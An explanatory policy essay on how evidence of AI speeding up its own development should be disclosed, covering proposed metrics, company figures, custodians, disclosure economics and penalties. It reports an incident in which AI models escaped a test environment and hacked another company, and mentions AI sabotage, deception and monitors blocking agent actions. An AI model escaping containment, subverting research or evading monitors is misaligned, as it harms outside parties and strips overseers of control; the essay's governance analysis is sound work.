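# Who Should Hold Confidential Evidence That AI Is Accelerating Its Own Development

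## What evidence of self-acceleration do AI companies hold, and why is it sensitive?

AI R&D automation is the use of artificial intelligence systems to do parts of AI research and development, such as proposing ideas, designing and running experiments, writing code and analysing results. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, already use AI this way and intend to do so more. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The most extreme form of automation is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post by the company behind the Claude models, states that Anthropic has not reached that point and that the outcome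 is not inevitable.

If AI speeds up AI research, dangerous capabilities would arrive sooner and people would have less time to respond, so governments and the public have an interest in learning of it early. Acceleration evidence is data on how much AI research AI systems do and whether this makes AI progress faster. Companies hold it in agent logs, computing budgets, staff surveys and the test scores of unreleased models. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. It warns that a large acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate in the outside world.

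Companies have reasons to keep the data private, some of them good. One possible solution is a custodian, a body that receives the evidence in confidence and decides who else may see it. No institution is yet generally accepted in that role.

### Automation without acceleration

Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating the share of research that AI performs as a measure of how fast research goes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines automation as the use of AI for parts of the research process and leaves its effect on speed as an open question. Toner and colleagues define automated AI R&D more broadly, as any use of AI that accelerates progress. That is reasonable for a workshop, but it makes acceleration part of the definition, and a custodian would need to ask separately whether AI is speeding up research.

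Suppose a research project takes ten days, eight for coding and two for human review. If an AI system cuts the coding to one day, the project takes three days, so it runs a little over three times as fast even though the coding runs eight times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the two days of review would keep the project from running more than five times as fast as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example at Anthropic, where human code review became the constraint once Claude was producing more of the code.

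The same arithmetic makes it hard to detect when the last human step is automated. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could do nearly all research tasks while progress still depended on one human activity, such as setting the overall research direction. Automating that activity might then speed up progress dramatically but change the metrics only slightly, say from 97% of tasks to 100%. Consistent with this worry, Anthropic reported in its June post that Claude matches or beats skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but falls well short in choosing which goals to pursue.

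The workshop participants with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced capabilities and the other expecting an early plateau. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data would reconcile the camps, because they start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Toner and colleagues still want the data collected, because existing benchmarks are too weak a basis for forecasting.

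### Fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues, most of them connected with the research organisation GovAI, propose 14 metrics in four groups and rate how sensitive each would be to disclose.

| Group | Metric | What it records | Sensitivity | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 1. AI scores on AI R&D tests | Performance on coding, replication and similar research tasks | Low | Companies may publish strong results and omit weak ones |
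| Experimental | 2. Comparison with people | Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Low to moderate | Could undercut marketing or alarm the public |
| Experimental | 3. Oversight red-teaming | How often monitoring catches an AI system told to sabotage research | Low to moderate | Detailed results expose ways to attack |
| Experimental | 4. Misalignment tests | Tendency and ability to deceive, sabotage or game a task | Low to moderate | Bad scores reflect on products |
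| Experimental | 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given score | Low to moderate | Shows which companies lag |
| Survey | 6. Staff views | Self-reported AI use and productivity | Low | Subjective, so of little use to rivals |
| Survey | 7. AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions on training runs, deployment and the like | High | Reveals strategy and internal decision-making |
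| Operational | 8. Researcher time | Hours by activity, from tracking software | Low to moderate | Reveals workflows; staff privacy |
| Operational | 9. Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI-generated work and when reviewers found them | Moderate to high | Reveals poor oversight |
| Operational | 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Moderate to high | Exposes vulnerabilities; damages confidence |
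| Organizational | 11. Headcount and performance | Researchers by team and seniority, and the spread of their output | Moderate to high | Salaries and targets are delicate |
| Organizational | 12. Compute distribution | Computing by use: training, experiments, internal agents, customers | High | Reveals resources and research productivity |
| Organizational | 13. Capital share | Computing costs as a share of R&D spending | Moderate | Reveals the structure of spending |
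| Organizational | 14. AI permission lists | What AI systems may do, and with how much human approval | Moderate to high | Reveals security practices and weaknesses |

The sensitivity ratings are the researchers' judgements, and nobody has measured what harm disclosure would do. Still, it is plausible that sensitivity rises as metrics move from what a model can do in a test to what happens inside the company. Benchmark scores can be published with little risk, but they are weak evidence of how much real research AI performs, because real research has vaguer goals, longer timescales and more coordination than a test. Records of computing use and high-stakes decisions are much more direct evidence, and they are the two metrics the researchers rate as highly sensitive.

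Compute efficiency is a partial exception because it tracks AI progress directly and its sensitivity is only low to moderate. But efficiency gains can come from human ideas, better data or larger training runs as well as from AI systems doing research, so determining their source still requires the more sensitive records.

Chan and colleagues single out four metrics for confidential reporting to governments, possibly as industry-wide aggregates: AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, compute distribution and capital share. They also warn that many of the 14 metrics are lagging indicators, so much of the chance to intervene may be gone by the time the numbers look worrying.

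### What one ratio can hide

The capital share shows why a custodian would need more than a finished statistic. The formula is simple:

$$
\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{compute costs for R\&D}}{\text{total R\&D spending, including labour, compute and other costs}} \times 100
$$

Suppose a company spends 6 units on compute, 3 on labour and 1 on everything else, so its capital share is 6/10, or 60%. If it doubles its compute spending and changes nothing else, the share rises to 12/16, or 75%. The company may only have paid for a bigger training run, or the price of chips may have risen, and the same researchers may be doing the same work as before. The higher share is therefore not enough to show that machines have taken over work from people.

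If the company keeps compute spending at 6 and uses AI to halve its labour bill, the share is 6/8.5, or about 71%. This version of the company, which automated a great deal, therefore reports a lower share than the version that automated nothing. If instead the price of computing halves while the company doubles the amount it uses and gives all of the extra to AI research agents, compute spending stays at 6 and the share at 60%, although the agents have far more computing.

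Chan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest reading the ratio alongside compute distribution, which separates compute used for training from compute used to run internal agents. Headcount also helps, but only to a limited extent, because AI can make the remaining human work more valuable before replacing it. A company could therefore be automating quickly while still hiring.

### The figures companies have published

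Anthropic has gone furthest in publishing such numbers. On 17 September 2026 it released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI, how well people and software oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Its headline finding was that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the technical meaning of "leads". The index behind it uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of measured work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and none had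 reached AL5.

Anthropic also reported that AI either collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026) said about 90% was done in "collaboration", which readers could easily take as separate from the 26%. According to Mint, the 90% figure includes the 26%, so AL3 alone accounts for somewhat over 64% of the work.

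Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and says it used its own models to make the ratings. A checker would want to know how the company sampled those records and what it counted as a unit of work, because 26% of tasks, 26% of hours and 26% of research value are different claims.

The oversight figures raise similar questions. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and a monitor screened every action before it took effect. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, a tiny share but still more than 21,000 decisions. Whether those blocked decisions are worrying depends on what the agents were trying to do, which is the kind of detail Chan and colleagues would have companies record for each subversion incident.

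Anthropic reported that in one sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of all computing for AI R&D and about 12% of the computing for research carried out by AI. Soni notes in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that work advancing safety and capability equally was counted as capability work. Counting it differently would have produced different figures for the same week.

None of these numbers measures how fast the models are improving. The best public source on that is an investigation by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and reported on 5 November. It estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto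 freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's wider plausible range for the acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times, and its very uncertain guess that AI use accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The estimate has risen quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's commentary on the METR report, notes that about six weeks earlier Anthropic's technical report on its Opus 5.5 model had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The equivalent report for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher still because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released, so an outsider with only the public models would have measured a smaller speed-up. Even this small gap matters, because it lies just below the doubling of pace that Anthropic's safety framework treats as a threshold.

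Even so, METR's number has weaknesses. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. METR's staff also disagreed about how to read the evidence.

Other figures from the same company are much larger. By June, Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a faster individual doesn't make an equally faster company. The code output, the self-reported productivity and the roughly twofold rate of improvement can all be accurate records of what was measured, but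 only the rate of improvement bears directly on acceleration.

OpenAI's description of its own progress is harder to assess. In early September the company published an update on automating research, which Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI as saying it is "making strong progress" towards its AI researcher. That could mean that agents now finish whole experiments alone, or that they finish them only after people step in to rescue the work. Records of the agents' tasks could show which is true.

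Small errors can also enter when raw data is summarized. METR (2026) reviewed the argument about automated R&D in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative. Because a single answer matters in a small survey, METR recommended a larger sample and other kinds of evidence. It also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration well before full automation.

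### Rivals, attackers and governments

Companies have three reasons for secrecy, each concerning a different reader.

Rivals could use the evidence to catch up. Data on how a company distributes its computing power shows how much it has and how productively its researchers use it. In 2024, many frontier developers stopped disclosing how much computing their main training runs used. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report, and by METR's account it removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could also give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the danger METR was studying. If he is right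 about the danger, withholding the details protects everyone as well as Anthropic's business, and even a company with no interest in profit would have reason to do it.

Attackers could use the evidence to break in or do damage. A permission list shows which AI agents can change production code without human approval, and a detailed record of failed oversight tests shows what the monitors miss. The risk depends heavily on the level of detail. An intruder would learn little from a statement that no AI system may alter production code on its own, but might learn a good deal from the full list of exceptions.

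Governments could use the evidence to intervene, and Chan and colleagues mention that companies might understate automation for this reason. Results showing that AI outperforms human researchers could also alarm the public by feeding fears of unemployment or uncontrollable acceleration.

A discreet and secure custodian would resolve the worry about rivals and most of the worry about attackers. The fear of intervention gives a company a motive for silence but gives the public no reason to accept that silence. If AI research is accelerating dangerously, a government that might act should know. A single record can raise all three concerns. A log of subversion incidents, for example, may expose a security hole, help a competitor and invite regulation, and a company that withholds it can cite whichever concern sounds best. McCandlish's explanation may well be the whole truth, but people who have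 not seen the redacted passages can't check it.

### Company, custodian and recipient

Any arrangement for sharing the evidence involves three roles. The company produces the data and, unless someone else sets a standard, chooses the definitions. The custodian examines the data in confidence and decides what may be shared. The recipient, which could be a government, a regulator or the public, gets the custodian's findings and may act on them. In the autumn investigation, METR examined the data but Anthropic could redact, so METR was only partly a custodian. Infobae reports that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thought ideal.

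Five criteria help compare candidates for the role. Access comes first, because the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 came from models that outsiders could not see. A custodian would regularly need to see raw records and unreleased results and to talk with staff.

Interpreting the records takes expertise. METR works on such questions full-time, yet its understanding of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times during the investigation. An office that merely received and filed the capital share each quarter would learn very little.

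Keeping the evidence secret means both not disclosing it to rivals and protecting it from theft. The more useful the collected evidence becomes, the more it is worth stealing, especially if one body holds data from several companies.

A custodian is independent to the extent that its findings don't depend on the goodwill of the company it examines or the wishes of a government with a stake in the result. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that AI companies have given it model access and usage credits, and it could not have done the Anthropic study without an invitation.

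The remaining criterion is authority to warn, meaning the power to tell a recipient that something is wrong, in enough detail to be believed, even when the company objects. This authority is in tension with secrecy, and whoever uses it may also lose access, because a company that shares data voluntarily can stop after the first unwelcome warning.

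## Why not simply publish the evidence?

If companies published their evidence of acceleration, nobody would have to break a confidence to raise an alarm, and no company could silence an evaluator by ending its access. Outsiders could recalculate a company's headline figures using different definitions and check whether the result still held. These advantages are large enough that secrecy needs a justification for each kind of data, and a company's general preference for privacy isn't one.

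### Opening all the research

The most radical proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In July 2026 it released Plan A, under which the United States and China would regulate frontier AI development jointly, so that neither had to fear the other was racing ahead. The plan depends on "total research transparency", which Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice*. Roughly, everyone can see whatever an AI researcher can see, such as training code or model designs, and can run any experiment a researcher can run. The main exceptions are customer data and model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model.

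Plan A would move training runs and experiments into dedicated data centres. Weights would sit in a sealed database that no human could read. Code and the AI systems' written reasoning would go into a second database, and anyone could request material from it. A public archive would keep a copy of whatever left the site. A cap of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would slow any attempt to smuggle out the weights. Most evidence of acceleration would then be available to the public on request, leaving very little for a custodian to hold.

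Much of the case for publishing the evidence concerns who gets to interpret it. Officials who want to regulate AI need advice from people who have seen the latest results, and most of those people work for AI companies. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project contrasts openness with AI projects that hoard secrets for competitive reasons. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* adds that academics and independent researchers could study evidence that only company insiders see now.

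The best practical evidence for this view is Cotra's experience at METR, where she had just spent months on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Every question METR put to the companies needed an obvious link to misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR could ask whether any model reasoned in a form that people cannot read (all four companies said no), but it could not ask for a detailed description of how a company trains its models. Cotra recalls in a footnote to *Total research transparency would be nice* that a friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

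The companies could redact what they had shared, so for months only a small group inside METR could discuss all of it. When METR could consult more widely, other researchers raised many considerations that the small group had missed. Cotra doesn't list them, so it is hard to tell whether any changed METR's conclusions. But a custodian would probably also rely on a few people who read the data and couldn't discuss it with outsiders, so it could miss things for the same reason.

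Openness would also make vague promises easier to enforce. For example, many companies have said they intend not to put "too much training pressure" on their models' written reasoning. Outsiders with full access could inspect the training and argue about whether a company had kept its word.

Cotra doubts that any of this will happen soon, because companies would lose very valuable intellectual property and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on third-party auditing, which is the work METR does, but thinks anything short of full transparency would make it harder to know whether AI systems deserve trust.

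### Publishing only the measurements

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes something much easier to adopt. Its 2026 report on automated AI R&D responds to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace such research. IFP recommends that companies publish information in five categories:

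- general AI capabilities and the science behind them, including how much each part of training contributes to progress
- performance on the tasks that make up AI research, from debugging to setting a team's direction
- each company's own automation, including how often people review AI work, how it divides its computing power, and how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones
- risk management and incidents
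- the documents that specify how a model should behave

The law currently requires little of this. According to IFP, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked other companies. IFP nevertheless recommends legal mandates only for risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and behaviour specifications. It would let companies decide whether to publish automation data, under pressure from their employees and industry bodies.

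IFP calls the commercial and geopolitical worries "manageable". It argues that most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the industry-level science, so publishing it would change little, and that the public interest in what each company is doing outweighs commercial sensitivity. IFP makes exceptions for cutting-edge breakthroughs and for some especially sensitive information that only the US government should see. It also points out that openness used to be normal. In 2020 OpenAI published details of the architecture, training and data of GPT-3, and in 2022 Google published detailed results on how a model's performance depends on computing power and data.

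The first reason is plausible for general science but doesn't apply to a company's internal accounts. The second is a judgement about priorities, and other researchers judge differently. IFP wants companies to publish how they divide their computing power, while Chan and colleagues, in their March study of metrics, favour confidential reporting.

### Reporting to officials and auditors

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in September 2026, shows the same preference for confidential channels. An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Chan, Winter and colleagues ask policymakers to consider requiring standardised reports "to governments and third-party auditors", and don't list the public as a recipient. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern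 AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) notes that the last three signed in a personal capacity, so the paper doesn't commit their employers to report anything.

To detect an intelligence explosion as it begins, governments would need the proposed reports to include the share of research contributions made by AI systems and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. To judge whether people still have control, they would need to know how a company decides to expand its internal use of AI systems for research, where those systems influence high-stakes decisions, and what incidents have occurred. According to the paper, current reporting rules either cover internal research use poorly or don't specify which indicators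 to report.

Governments would also want to estimate how likely an explosion is. For this, the paper uses a quantity called the returns to research effort, written $r$. Suppose AI systems have taken over all AI research. Better software then gives a company more and better artificial researchers, but new ideas become harder to find. If $r$ is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the gain in researchers and progress fades. If $r$ equals 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if $r$ is above 1, it accelerates for as long as $r$ stays there. The paper cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI. At those values, with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. The estimates are very uncertain, and improving them requires data on how companies divide research spending between people, computing for experiments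 and computing to run AI workers.

Chan, Winter and colleagues also suggest that independent evaluators examine AI systems before companies use them internally, or work inside certain companies as auditors or supervisors. They suggest applying the strictest requirements only to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or above a set level of it.

### What publication could cost

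Publication helps rivals most when it covers methods. The AI Futures Project roughly guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to others under total transparency. It estimates about 47% if research happened behind a security boundary but redacted reports and the researchers could leave. Only confining the researchers to the site would lower the figure to about 14%. The group says it has no security expertise, so these numbers are weak evidence. But if they are roughly right, ordinary secrecy protects less than one might expect, because researchers can memorise an idea and take it with them.

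Plan A accepts the leaks because its designers fear bad regulation more than covert AI projects. They also expect companies to race less for discoveries that they would have to share immediately. That second argument works only if the same rule binds everyone. A company or country that opened its research alone would give away its methods and get nothing in return.

Measurements usually reveal less to a rival than methods do. A rival couldn't work out how to build Claude from the fact that it leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research. But some measurements come close to revealing methods. IFP wants companies to break down their progress by source, including different kinds of training and improvements in data, and a competitor could use that breakdown to decide where to invest. Governments also have a reason to be cautious, because they can publish a confidential figure later but can't take back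 one that a rival has read.

A second worry is that news of acceleration would speed up a race. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that this prospect could push rivals to strike first or threaten to. A credible public report that one company's research had suddenly doubled in speed might have that effect.

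But companies already announce their ambitions and most impressive results, so rivals hear the alarming news anyway and can't check it. IFP reports that in August, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up in AI progress, while Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested a steeper trend since its Mythos models. A foreign government had to guess which to believe. Better evidence could have calmed it or alarmed it further. METR later found a roughly 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, which suggests it would have been more alarmed. But a government that plans for a race it wrongly believes is happening is also dangerous. The September paper recommends that countries share incidents and develop norms for reporting early-warning indicators, which would inform rival states without making everything public.

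Requiring companies to publish every test in which their models misbehave could also lead them to run fewer such tests. The AI Futures Project concedes that total transparency could discourage this kind of research, because companies could not hide embarrassing results. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 AI-related 8-K filings, the notices in which US companies tell investors about significant events, and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. This is only indirect evidence about testing, because the filings show what companies choose to disclose, but a company that leaves bad news out of a notice may also prefer not to collect it.

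A law can reduce this problem by specifying the metric, the method and the reporting date, so that a missing figure is as easy to notice as a bad one. IFP's voluntary approach avoids punishing companies that measure a lot, but lets them omit whatever they like. Confidential reporting reduces the fear of embarrassment more than the fear of regulation, because an official who receives a worrying figure in private can still act on it.

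### Summaries for the public, records for a custodian

These objections are stronger for some data than for others, which is the main argument for tiered disclosure, in which the public gets summaries and a custodian gets the records behind them. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing some metrics only with auditors or key government decision makers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, has a similar structure. According to IFP, developers would publish their risk frameworks, send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

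For acceleration evidence, one workable division would be:

| Evidence | Public summary | Custodian's records |
|---|---|---|
| AI R&D test scores | All results on an agreed set of tests, including poor ones | Full test logs and access to unreleased models |
| Staff surveys | Questions, response rate and overall results | Individual answers, without names |
| Share of research done by AI | The share, the unit of work and the sampling method | The sampled work and the ratings |
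| Compute efficiency | Yearly rate of improvement | The training records behind it |
| Subversion incidents | Number and severity | Detailed logs and the weaknesses involved |
| Compute distribution | Rounded or delayed shares | Current usage by project |
| High-stakes decisions | Which kinds always need human approval | Records of particular decisions |

AI developers could publish test scores and staff surveys with little risk, since readers would learn almost nothing from them about how to build a better model. Publishing definitions and sampling methods would be even less risky, and would let outsiders spot a misleading headline claim even without the data. Publishing compute efficiency would be somewhat riskier, but it seems worthwhile because the evidence is so direct.

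Compute distribution is a harder case. Chan and colleagues think that outside groups could start estimating it, along with researcher headcount, from public sources. A rival would therefore learn from a rounded figure only how far off its own estimate was, though that could matter if the company disclosing the figure had an unusual strategy.

Someone still needs to check public summaries against the records. According to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan, the lead author of the September paper, told reporters that the evaluations companies publish before releasing a model may not represent how the model has been used. A custodian with access to internal use could find a gap that readers cannot detect from the published score.

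### Checking the custodian

Under tiered disclosure, outside researchers can no longer check the custodian's reading of the confidential part. Suppose a custodian uses secret spending data to estimate $r$ and publishes a value of 1.1, which implies that progress would accelerate after full automation. Another researcher, treating the cost of experiments differently, might get 0.9 from the same data and conclude that progress would fade. The two could argue about the method if the data were public, but the second researcher would never know from the summary alone that the conclusion depended on it.

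Honest experts could easily disagree about what the evidence shows. A custodian staffed from one of the two camps that Toner and colleagues describe might read an ambiguous record as a warning, while the other camp would see a plateau. If the evidence were kept secret, outsiders could not see the data or learn that experts disagreed about it.

A custodian could limit the damage by publishing its calculations without the sensitive inputs. It could also give the same records to a second team with different views and publish any dissent. Neither measure replaces open criticism, because someone still has to choose the second team, and the considerations that surprised METR came from outsiders.

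Delayed release would help more. The details of a computing budget probably lose much of their commercial value within a year or two, but they would still be useful for checking the custodian's work. If the law set a release date in advance, outside researchers could eventually compare each of the custodian's private judgements with the records behind it. This check would come too late to correct a missed warning during a fast acceleration, but it would give the custodian a reason to be careful and the public some basis for deciding whether to trust its next report.

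## Would companies report the truth?

A careful custodian can still reach the wrong conclusion if a company gives it bad data. Companies have motives both to overstate and to understate how much AI is accelerating its own development, and which motive is stronger probably depends on who will read the evidence.

Companies have a reason to exaggerate their progress when marketing and recruiting. Chan and colleagues think some might volunteer flattering staff surveys, and a company that leads on compute efficiency may advertise that too. A company also looks more valuable to investors if it seems close to automating its own research. In a confidential report to a government, however, fear of intervention gives a company a reason to understate its progress. Individual researchers also have reputations to protect, so if a survey asks how much an AI system contributed to a major decision they made,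 they may play down its part.

These opposing motives give a custodian one easy check, which is to compare a company's confidential reports with its public claims. A company that tells investors AI has transformed its research but tells the custodian that little has changed needs to explain the difference. But public claims are often too vague to contradict. For example, Chan, Winter and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that AI assistance is "used in practically all parts of the company".

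### What silence reveals

Companies might report without being forced to. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued, in separate papers, that under certain conditions a company will disclose even unflattering information, because outsiders assume the worst if it stays silent. Economists call this unravelling.

Suppose a custodian knows that each company's research speed-up is between 1 (no acceleration) and 3, with every value equally likely, and that each company wants to look as slow as possible. If all of them stay silent, the custodian assumes the average, 2. Every company with a true speed-up below 2 then gains by proving it. Once they have done so, the custodian knows the silent companies are between 2 and 3 and assumes 2.5, so those below 2.5 prove theirs too. This continues until only a company at exactly 3 has nothing to gain from speaking, and the custodian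 can infer its speed-up from its silence.

The argument needs disclosure to cost nothing and everyone to know that the company has the information. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, covers two later models that drop these assumptions. Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a cost of disclosure. Call the cost $c$ and measure it in the same units as the speed-up, so that $c = 0.25$ means a company would accept looking 0.25 faster than it is to avoid disclosing. Companies below some cut-off $t$ disclose and the rest stay silent. A company exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way:

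$$
t + c = \frac{t + 3}{2}, \quad \text{so} \quad t = 3 - 2c
$$

With $c = 0.25$, every company above 2.5 stays silent. With $c = 0.5$, the cut-off falls to 2 and half of all companies stay silent. For acceleration evidence, the cost $c$ includes lost trade secrets and the risk of a leak, so a breach at the custodian would make more companies stay silent. The silent companies are the ones accelerating fastest, and a custodian most needs to hear from them.

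Ronald Dye's 1985 model makes disclosure free but leaves outsiders unsure whether the company knows anything. A silent company might be hiding a bad figure, or it might never have measured. If $q$ is the share of companies that have measured, the cut-off equals the average speed-up among all the silent companies, both those with no figure (whose average is 2) and those hiding one above $t$:

$$
t = \frac{2(1-q) + q \cdot \frac{3-t}{2} \cdot \frac{3+t}{2}}{(1-q) + q \cdot \frac{3-t}{2}}
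$$

If half the companies have measured, the cut-off is about 2.17, and about 41% of those with a figure can stay silent and be mistaken for companies that have none. If 90% have measured, the cut-off rises only to about 2.52, and roughly a quarter of those with a figure still stay silent. A company therefore benefits if others think it doesn't measure.

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office said such attacks might be "the tip of the iceberg" and that nobody knew the full scope because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that it had made an "extensive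 and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would keep sharing information with the attorney general. Whether or not Bonta's suspicion is right, a state that has to sue is unlikely to get its answers quickly.

### When concealment pays

In both models a company can stay silent but can't lie. Smith's notes make this explicit: whatever the company discloses is true, for example because an auditor has certified it. Without an auditor, a company can simply send a false figure. A company that cares only about money gains from doing so when

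$$
G > p \times F
$$

where $G$ is what it gains by hiding the truth, $p$ is the probability that someone detects the lie and $F$ is the penalty if they do.

Current laws set very different values for $F$. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI law, allows a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation. The codified text, Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), has the same limit. Amendments had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. In the EU, the European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines on providers of general-purpose AI models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can be fined for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even through negligence.

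For a company with an assumed turnover of $20 billion and a 50% chance of detection, the numbers are:

| Maximum penalty | $F$ | Expected penalty, $p \times F$ | Time to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | $500,000 | 13 minutes |
| California, before amendment | $10 million | $5 million | About 2 hours |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $600 million | $300 million | 5.5 days |

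Now suppose a product brings in a tenth of the company's revenue, and an honest report would lead a government to delay it by one month. The delay would cost the company about $167 million in sales, though less in profit. If the company counts all of that $167 million as its gain from hiding the truth, California's penalty wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. The EU penalty would deter it if the chance of detection were above about 28%. Better detection would therefore matter much more under the EU rule.

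Actual penalties could be lower than these maximums. The Commission must keep a fine proportionate to the gravity and duration of the offence. California's rule against misleading statements exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a low figure based on a defensible definition would probably go unpunished. The rule also covers only statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its own safety framework, and a false figure for research speed might not count as either.

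On the other hand, a company risks more than a fine under one law. Each false report could count as a separate violation. Bonta's lawsuit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, so the $1 million cap doesn't limit it. He wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he describes (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Companies may also prefer stricter rules for the whole industry to being distrusted themselves. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

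### How banks misreported LIBOR

In one well-documented case, banks sent false figures to a body that combined them into LIBOR, the London Inter-Bank Offered Rate. LIBOR was supposed to measure what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. The British Bankers' Association (BBA), the banks' own trade body, ran it for ten currencies and fifteen borrowing periods, according to the Wheatley Review (2012), an official British inquiry. Lenders and traders around the world used the rate, and an earlier Wheatley Review discussion paper put the face value of transactions that referred to it at $300 trillion or more.

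Each working day a panel of banks submitted estimates of their own borrowing costs. The calculation agent, Thomson Reuters, ranked them, discarded the highest and lowest quarters and averaged the rest. This trimming made it harder, but not impossible, for one bank to distort the result. Suppose eight banks submit 3.0%, 3.1% and so on up to 3.7%. After the agent drops the top two and the bottom two, the average is 3.35%. If the bank at 3.7% submits 3.0% instead, the average falls to 3.25%. The agent discards that bank's figure in both cases, but the false figure changes which other banks' figures it averages. If all eight banks lower their submissions by 0.3 points, the average also falls by 0.3 points and no bank stands out.

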